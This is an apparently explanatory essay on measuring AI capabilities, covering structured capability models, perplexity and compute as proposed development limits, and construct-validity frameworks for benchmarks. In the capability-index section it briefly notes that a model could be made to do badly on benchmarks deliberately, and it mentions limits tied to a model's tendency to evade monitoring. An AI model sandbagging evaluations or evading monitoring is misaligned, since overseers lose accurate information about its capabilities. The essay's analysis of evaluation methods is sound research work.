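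Suppose that scores in mathematics and translation have a correlation of 0.90 across many models, and that their correlations with the logarithm of model size are 0.95 and 0.93. Holding size constant reduces the correlation between the two skills to 0.14, so among models of the same size, one that is good at mathematics is only slightly more likely to be good at translation. A factor analyst who looked only at the scores might conclude that one general ability explains both.

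Kearns thinks scaling laws have the opposite fault. They account for model size but treat each benchmark score as an exact measure of capability. A formula fitted this way partly reflects quirks of the benchmarks, such as faulty questions, so it predicts scores on other benchmarks less well.

Kearns combines scaling laws and factor models in a "structured capabilities" model. A language model's size influences several capabilities, as in a scaling law, and those capabilities influence its scores, with measurement error, as in a factor model. Kearns fitted all three models to many results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, which ranks open models. The combined model did better than the factor models on measures of fit that penalise complexity, and better than the scaling laws at predicting benchmarks outside the data used for fitting.

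The second result matters more, because predicting scores on new benchmarks is a harder test than fitting existing scores. Neither result proves that the capabilities exist as separate causes of the scores. The method also needs each model's size, which the developers of most leading commercial models do not publish.

### Joining two versions of a test

A central finding of Costa's audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts is that information about commercial models is missing. The audit covers the public record up to 12 August 2026 and includes 62 selected systems, 35 with open weights and 27 closed. Estimates of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, exist for all the open systems but only eight of the closed ones. METR time horizons exist for 26 systems, all closed. Only seven systems in this record have both and can be used to relate time horizon to training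 compute.

Costa also tested what happens when a benchmark's makers replace it. For seven systems that METR had measured with both versions of its task set, Costa fitted

log₂(new horizon) = α + β log₂(old horizon)

A β of 1 would mean that the revision multiplied every horizon by the same factor and left the doubling time unchanged. The estimate was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. The old doubling time for models since 2023 was 165 days. Dividing it by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 days METR obtained with the new tasks. A forecaster who combined old values for early models with new values for later ones could mistake part of the revision's effect for faster progress.

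The comparison includes only seven systems, and leaving out one at a time gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. A sample this small has an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems. Costa's method also treats the old horizons as exact, although their confidence intervals are wide.

The second comparison covers six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope depended on how Costa transformed the scores before fitting the line:

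| Scores expressed as | Slope from MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Log odds | 0.976 |
| Probit (position on a bell curve) | 1.043 |
| Percentages | 1.312 |
| Logarithms | 1.984 |

To see why, suppose two models score 80% and 90% on the old test and 55% and 75% on the new one. In percentage points, the gap between them grows from 10 to 20, so the slope is 2. In log odds, it grows only from 0.81 to 0.90, so the slope is about 1.1. All four transformations keep the models in the same order, so we can't use the order to tell which transformation is right.

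The slope near 1 is a weak reason to prefer log odds. It suggests that the new test is simply a harder version of the old, but the interval runs from 0.793 to 1.159, and the comparison could not have detected a modest departure from 1. Costa points out that MMLU-Pro also changed the questions, the number of answer options and the amount of reasoning required, so the two tests may not measure the same construct. Costa proposes testing a planned group of systems, spread across the range of ability, on both versions. Open-weight models suit this because anyone can run them again years later.

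### Perplexity as a speed limit

In late 2026 the choice of scale became a practical dispute about how to limit AI progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity. Pachocki argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text.

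As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, log-perplexity is a model's average loss per token. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th of n tokens, then

L = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^L

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the log-perplexity is 0.92 and the perplexity is 2.5. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Evaluators can measure perplexity before a model has learned to follow instructions, and they won't run out of questions as they could with an exam.

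OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models, from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased model, on computer code kept out of training. Pachocki expects models to gain new transformative abilities and become harder to audit when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until their methods for understanding and monitoring AI reached a specified milestone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Cotra of METR calling perplexity a natural metric for such limits.

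### The same text in different tokens

Perplexity per token depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its models' perplexity. Suppose two models give the same document the same total probability, with a negative logarithm of 900. If one model splits the document into 1,000 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.90. If the other splits it into 1,300, its log-perplexity is 0.69, which is inside the range Pachocki singles out, even though both models predict the document equally well.

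Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove this difference, but the loss would still depend on the choice of text. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for a change of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of held-out text is small. Several companies could share a limit only if it were measured on a common text that none of them had trained on.

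Lower perplexity does not guarantee higher accuracy either, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves. Suppose one model predicts nine out of ten tokens correctly, each with a probability of 0.9, but gives the correct tenth token a probability of only 0.01. Its log-perplexity is 0.56. A second model predicts eight tokens correctly, each with a probability of 0.7. For the other two, it gives the correct token a probability of 0.4 and a wrong token a higher one. The second model is less accurate, but its log-perplexity is lower, at 0.47, because it never gives a correct token a very low probability.

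### What happens after pretraining

Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The main objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code, solve scientific problems and act as assistants.

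极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese commentary, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of the capability index. The last column adds the capabilities that Ho and colleagues had estimated a year earlier:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Estimate by Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
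| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, but their scores rose by 22 points. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Claude Sonnet's score also rose, from 130 to 140, between versions 3.5 and 3.7 with almost no change in loss.

The last two columns differ mainly in their zero point and unit. A line through the values for GPT-4o and o3 converts the estimate for o1 to 142.2 and the one for GPT-4.5 to 136.5, both within half a point of Anthropic's figures. This agreement suggests that the spacing of these models depends little on who does the analysis, but it is not independent confirmation, because the two sets of estimates probably share many benchmark results.

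Part of the rise from GPT-4o to o3 may come from training on similar tasks. Like METR's task set, such an index favours work that a program can score, and developers use the same kind of work for reinforcement learning.

According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. In the meantime, they could look for better training methods and then advance quickly once the limit rose.

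The first objection may be stronger in some periods than in others. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so perplexity would not have reflected most of the progress in that period. The loss fell steeply again from GPT-5.3 onwards, so perplexity may track the newest models better than it tracked those of 2024 and 2025.

A limit based on the capability index would include the effects of reinforcement learning, but developers can calculate a model's score only after training it. The index also needs benchmarks hard enough for the best models, and a company could keep its model's score down by making the model do badly on them deliberately. Like perplexity, the index doesn't measure whether a model tries to evade monitoring.

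### Training compute as a limit

Compute is the easiest of the three to control in advance, because a company can estimate the number of operations before it starts training. But compute is an input to training and doesn't measure what the resulting model can do. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year as training methods improve. At that rate, if the limit stayed at 10²⁶ operations, developers could in two years build models as capable as those that would take 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations with today's methods. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a factor of 50 a year.

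According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI news site 机器之心, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A limit at that level would not have affected them. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute because greater efficiency accounts for much of the recent acceleration in AI research.

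A limit on all the compute a company uses to improve its models, not only the final training run, would also cover experiments with new methods. It would first require a definition of the work that counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to avoid it. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress.

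Both sides of the dispute want more than one measure. Pachocki would base limits on perplexity "and other measurements", and according to 极客慢生活, Kaplan wants limits to depend on a model's capability after all training and its tendency to evade monitoring. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute. A limit based on several measures needs a rule for cases where they conflict, as loss and the capability index do for GPT-4.5 and o3.

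## A formal theory of measurement for AI

When two measures disagree, as pretraining loss and the capability index do about GPT-4.5 and o3, it helps to know exactly what each one implies about the models. Perrier proposes that every measurement claim about an AI system should come with a formal statement of its assumptions. The proposal, a short outline from July 2025, combines the representational theory of measurement, which maps objects to numbers, with measure theory, the mathematics behind probability. It also draws on psychological testing and metrology, the science of physical measurement.

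### What a claim has to declare

A declaration has four parts:

- the empirical system, which consists of the objects and the relations among them
- the numerical system, which consists of the numbers and the relations among those
- the mapping f, which gives each object its number
- the transformations of the numbers that leave the meaning of the claim unchanged

The mapping has to preserve order, as it does for the lengths of rods. This means that one object has at least as much of the property as another if and only if its number is at least as large. Perrier's paper prints the inequality between the numbers backwards, which would give the smaller number to the object with more of the property.

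| Part of the declaration | "Training run A used twice as much electricity as run B" | "Model A is more capable than model B" |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical system | Training runs, ordered by electricity use, which adds up across runs | Language models, ordered by capability on a stated set of tasks |
| Numerical system | Positive numbers, with order and addition | Real numbers, with order only |
| Mapping | The meter reading in kilowatt-hours | One score for each model |
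| Permitted transformations | Multiplication by a positive constant | Any strictly increasing function |

The declaration for electricity works, because the ratio between the two runs is the same in any unit.

No mapping f can satisfy the declaration for capability if each of two models scores higher on a different task. Suppose model A scores 80% in programming and 60% in translation, while model B scores 70% and 75%. If "at least as capable" means doing at least as well on every task, then neither model is at least as capable as the other. But for any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other. The order-preserving condition would therefore make one model at least as capable as the other whatever numbers f gives them, which contradicts the scores.

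An evaluator can repair the claim by limiting it to programming. The evaluator can also keep both scores and use pairs of scores as the numerical system, where one pair exceeds another only if it is at least as high in both entries and higher in one. This preserves the relation exactly but does not rank A and B. A weighted average does rank them, with A ahead if programming gets more than 60% of the weight and B ahead if it gets less. The declaration shows which weights were chosen but gives no reason to prefer them.

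Additive conjoint measurement, a technique Perrier mentions, could supply the weights. Suppose users rank models that differ in accuracy and speed. If the rankings meet certain consistency conditions, accuracy and speed can each be scored on an interval scale so that the sum of the two scores reproduces the order. One condition is that if users prefer the more accurate of two equally fast models at one speed, they do so at every speed. However, the resulting scales would describe what users value rather than how capable the models are.

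Random variation in scores can leave two models unranked even on a single task. Perrier suggests treating a model's score as a random variable and comparing whole distributions, for instance by first-order stochastic dominance. Model A dominates model B if A is at least as likely as B to reach every possible score, and more likely to reach some. Suppose A is equally likely to score 40, 60 or 80, and B is equally likely to score 55, 60 or 62. A is more likely to reach 80 and B is more likely to reach 50, so neither dominates.

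### Observables as functions of a system's state

Perrier defines an AI observable as a measurable function

φ: (Ω, F) → (ℝ, B(ℝ))

Ω is the set of all possible states of the system, and F is the collection of sets of states that the available measurements can distinguish. B(ℝ) contains the intervals of real numbers and the sets built from them. A function that assigns a real number to each state is measurable if, for every set in B(ℝ), the states that the function maps into that set form a set in F. The available measurements can then determine whether the function's value lies in any given range.

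Suppose a model facing a question can be in one of three states: it works out the right answer, recites the right answer from memory, or gives a wrong answer. An evaluator who sees only the answer can measure whether it is correct, but not whether the model worked it out, because worked-out and recited answers look the same.

According to Perrier, this definition can show that a proposed measurement is ill-defined. If nobody can express a property as a measurable function of the system's state, the property lacks a mathematical foundation. Vague notions such as understanding and consciousness would need a precise procedure before anyone could measure them.

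The measurability condition excludes very little in practice. A model with eight billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(128 billion) possible settings, which is a finite number. If F contains every set of these settings, every function of them is measurable, because the settings that give values in any particular range form one of those sets. A count of the 1s in the model's files would be a valid observable, even if it were labelled "understanding". On a continuous state space, mathematicians can construct functions that fail the condition, but practical scoring procedures don't produce them.

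Nobody has settled which number each state should get for understanding, so understanding is not yet a function and the condition cannot be applied to it. Once someone chooses a rule, even an arbitrary one, the condition usually holds, but measure theory doesn't help in choosing a good rule.

The condition is more useful for describing what outsiders cannot measure. Two settings of a network's parameters can give identical outputs for every input and still have different local learning coefficients, so the coefficient is not an observable for someone who sees only the outputs. To write down Ω, an evaluator also has to say what the system includes. METR's time horizons describe a model and its scaffold together, so a state has to specify both.

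### Five layers, from hardware to groups

Perrier divides an AI system into five layers because no single method suits all of them:

| Layer | Examples of what evaluators can observe | How they can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Voltage, heat, power use | Instruments calibrated to standard units |
| Systems | Delay and throughput of the software that runs the model | Established engineering measurements |
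| Algorithm or model | Weights, training gradients | Direct reading, but the meaning is often unclear |
| Task or behaviour | Answers, actions, accuracy | Task scores, and statistical models for the capabilities behind them |
| Contextual or emergent | Cooperation, theory of mind, alignment with human values | Inference from many indicators, without settled definitions |

The layers mark where physical measurement stops being enough, but they affect one another. For example, the number of requests that a server handles at once belongs to the systems layer, but it changed the words that Qwen3-235B wrote about Richard Feynman. Perrier acknowledges that the list of layers is incomplete and has overlaps, and wants principles that relate measurements at different layers. The outline does not supply those principles, so an evaluator cannot use it to calculate how a change in one layer will affect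 another.

### What benchmark papers report

A declaration can be formally perfect and still describe the wrong test. For example, counting correct answers on GSM8K ranks models, but doesn't show that the ranking reflects reasoning. Another group of researchers therefore starts from construct validity.

The largest review of current practice is the one by Bean and colleagues. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and used keywords to narrow these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then removed articles that did not introduce a suitable benchmark, which left 522, and 29 experts selected 445 of those for review. Besides the missing evidence of validity and the contested definitions, the experts found weaknesses in how benchmark makers choose tasks:

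- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 12.3% took all of their questions from data that happened to be readily available.
- 61.2% measured something their makers described as a combination of several abilities.
- 35.2% of the articles compared the benchmark with others for similar phenomena.

Questions chosen for convenience can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. An exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on it does not predict how the model will handle large numbers. Bean and colleagues made a checklist of such problems and applied it to GSM8K. They judged the benchmark generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but scores drop on new questions of the same kind, probably because models had seen some of the originals in training. They also wanted a clearer account of how GSM8K's questions relate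 to logical reasoning in general.

The review covers peer-reviewed conference papers, so it leaves out many benchmarks that AI companies publish themselves. It also records only what the papers report, so a benchmark published without evidence of validity may still be valid, though its users have no way to know.

### From an idea to a number

*Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a four-level framework that political scientists use for contested concepts such as democracy. The background concept is the range of meanings that people attach to a term. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, including what would count as evidence for it. Measurement instruments are tools such as scoring rules and instructions for human raters. Measurements are the results of applying those instruments to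 data.

Suppose that a company wants to measure how much a chatbot demeans social groups. The researchers would proceed as follows:

1. Choose the groups, and define demeaning text by specific patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease.
2. Write instructions for raters, train the raters, and decide how to combine their counts.
3. Draw a sample of the chatbot's answers and have the raters count the patterns.
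4. Check the validity of the results, and revise the definition or the tools if necessary.

An answer with two animal comparisons and one disease comparison would score 3. At the last step, someone with a disability might object that the definition doesn't count calling disabled people "inspirational". Better raters would not fix this flaw in the definition. If two teams use the same definition and get different counts, the problem is in the tools or the data.

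Many benchmarks lack an explicit definition of what they measure. Wallach and colleagues cite two widely used tests of stereotyping whose makers gave only a general definition and left crowdworkers to apply their own understanding. The workers could disagree, for instance, about whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype.

Combining this approach with Perrier's would catch errors that each misses alone. Wallach and colleagues add up the patterns to get the extent of demeaning text. Perrier's declaration would show that an answer with four patterns is not necessarily twice as demeaning as one with two. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* proposes a different declaration, in which every task is stated as measuring the amount of a concept in a population of instances. This form requires evaluators to name the population that their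 sample represents, which Perrier's four parts do not explicitly require.

### Starting from the claim

Most people who use a benchmark did not design it and cannot change it. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore ask which claims an existing test can support. They distinguish constructs from criteria, which evaluators can measure directly. The evidence needed depends on the distance between the test and the claim:

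| Claim based on a score in GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science | Most important evidence |
|---|---|
| The model answers such questions accurately | The test covers the relevant topics, and results carry over to new settings |
| The model will do well in a doctoral qualifying exam | GPQA scores predict exam scores |
| The model has a general ability to reason | GPQA scores agree with other tests of reasoning, differ from tests of unrelated abilities and reflect the expected parts of reasoning |

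For the claim about answering such questions, Salaudeen and colleagues note that experts wrote the questions and that other experts do much better than non-experts, which suggests that the test requires specialised knowledge. But GPQA may omit some topics, and the GPQA paper does not compare the results with those of other science tests.

If GPQA reliably predicted exam results, a university could use it to predict them without a theory of reasoning, even if psychologists still disagreed about what it measures. Allowing such uses is the framework's main practical advantage over one that rejects every imperfect benchmark. The prediction still has to hold for the models in question, since a relationship found in older models could disappear when developers start training on similar questions.

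### Networks of tested relations

Claims about reasoning need more than prediction. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should define such constructs by their relations to other constructs and to observable tasks. The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl called this a nomological network in 1955. Freiesleben's method has four steps:

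1. Specify the network. A well-supported theory of human abilities connects reasoning to tasks such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism, and to other abilities such as working memory.
2. Build a benchmark for each task, and check that two independent benchmarks for the same task agree.
3. Combine the task scores into a reasoning score, and test the expected relations across many models. Reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.
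4. If the results contradict the network, revise the benchmarks or the network.

Suppose that reasoning scores correlate at 0.2 with working memory and 0.8 with emotional intelligence. The tests may be faulty, or a theory of human abilities may not fit language models. We can't tell which from the data alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature. Changing the theory's network of relations between abilities would also change what "reasoning" means, so two groups with different networks would use the same word for different things.

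Freiesleben starts from human psychology because people who hear that a model can reason will expect of it what they would expect of a person. Networks may also be easier to test on models than on people, since a model can take hundreds of tests without getting tired.

Model size complicates the third step because it can make unrelated skills correlate, as Kearns argued in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Researchers need to remove the influence of size or general ability before they test for independence. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) suggests predicting each score from the main pattern shared by all benchmarks, then subtracting that prediction from the score.

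### Whether capability is a real property

These approaches differ over what a capability is. A realist thinks a capability is an objective property of a system, which tests detect more or less well. An operationalist thinks "capability" means only the result of a specified procedure, such as a score on a particular benchmark. Perrier adopts "methodological realism", assuming that stable hidden attributes exist and treating consistent, predictive measurements as evidence for them.

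The best argument for realism is that a test can be wrong. Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark, and its developers then accidentally train it on the questions. It now scores 95% on the benchmark but still gets 60% on new questions of the same kind. If capability is just the benchmark score, the model has become much more capable. Most people would say the test has stopped working, which makes sense only if there is something the test was supposed to detect.

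Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, develop this view by treating capabilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, and engineers measure its fragility by finding the force that would break it. In the same way, an evaluator could test a model's addition on longer and longer numbers and report the length at which it succeeds half the time. Formally, the evaluator estimates

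p(v | π, θ)

where v is the behaviour, π describes the task and θ stands for the properties of the system. The evaluator has to choose and measure the relevant features in π before testing the system. Otherwise "difficult" just means "whatever models fail", which is the objection that Voudouris and colleagues raise to most uses of item response theory in AI.

They compare an average benchmark score to measuring the temperature of tea with eight makeshift indicators, such as whether a piece of chocolate melts or a hand flinches. If five respond, the tea has a temperature of "62.5%". This figure tends to rise with the real temperature, but it also depends on which indicators were at hand and gives no information about hotter drinks. METR's time horizon comes closer to what they ask for, because METR measures how long most tasks take humans separately from the agents' results. However, human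 time is an imperfect guide to difficulty.

Operationalists can reply that nobody has found the property that realists describe. According to Freiesleben, research on the internal workings of models has mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition, not for reasoning as a whole. Two laboratories can settle whether a model scores 80% on specified questions with a specified prompt, but they may never agree on whether it understands the questions. Results also change with the prompt and the scaffold, so a realist has to explain which result shows the true capability. The essay *General capability* suggests that it might be better to stop treating AI capability as a quantity, at least until a theory supports doing so.

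A serious drawback of strict operationalism is that it makes each benchmark a separate concept. The results of two reasoning tests could never conflict, because the tests would measure different things. Evaluators also could not use a score to draw conclusions about untested tasks, which are usually the reason for testing. Freiesleben takes a position between the two views, in which evaluators can talk about reasoning if the scores fit the network, without claiming that reasoning exists as a separate cause inside the model.

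Researchers can test the realist view one ability at a time. If addition is a stable disposition, a curve fitted to results on numbers of up to 20 digits should predict results on 30-digit numbers. Reasoning has no comparable scale, because researchers do not yet know which features of a problem make it hard for language models. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that adding propensities (what a system tends to do) to estimates of a system's capabilities improved predictions of its performance. This fits the realist view, but an operationalist could use the same estimates as convenient summaries.

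### Whether the frameworks improve evaluations

The most direct evidence comes from finding faulty questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) applied statistics from measurement theory to models' answers and detected invalid questions that simpler checks often miss. For example, if strong models get a question wrong and weak ones get it right, the answer key may be mistaken. Correcting such questions improves the benchmark. But the results depend on which statistical criterion the researchers choose, and the method does not show whether the questions cover the right subject.

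*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* tested 56 benchmarks for convergent and discriminant validity and found substantial problems in some of them. The findings held separately for 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released later. These results show that validity checks can reveal problems in benchmarks already in use, but not that anyone has fixed those problems. Kearns's model predicted scores on new benchmarks better than scaling laws did, which is evidence that separating capability from measurement error improves predictions.

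Other researchers have begun to use validity to judge published evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades studies with the same three ratings that Salaudeen and colleagues use: reasonable, proceed with caution, and insufficient. A study can get the top rating for construct validity only if it defines its construct precisely and rules out alternative explanations, such as a model simply following instructions. These ratings should help readers avoid trusting weak studies, but they do not change the studies themselves.

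*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) finds that few researchers explicitly assess the validity of AI benchmarks. It calls for developers to publish results for individual questions, because most validity checks need them. A stronger test of the frameworks would have some teams build a benchmark with one of them and others build it without one, then compare how well the scores predict performance in real work.

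No published evaluation appears to have used Perrier's declaration or definition of an observable. Perrier promised a more extensive treatment in the outline, but none seems to have appeared by December 2026, and the paper's public record shows only the version of 8 July 2025. In the June 2026 edition of their book, which covers some of the same topics, Truong and Koyejo wrote that the field still had "comparatively little theory" about how to produce and interpret evaluation results.
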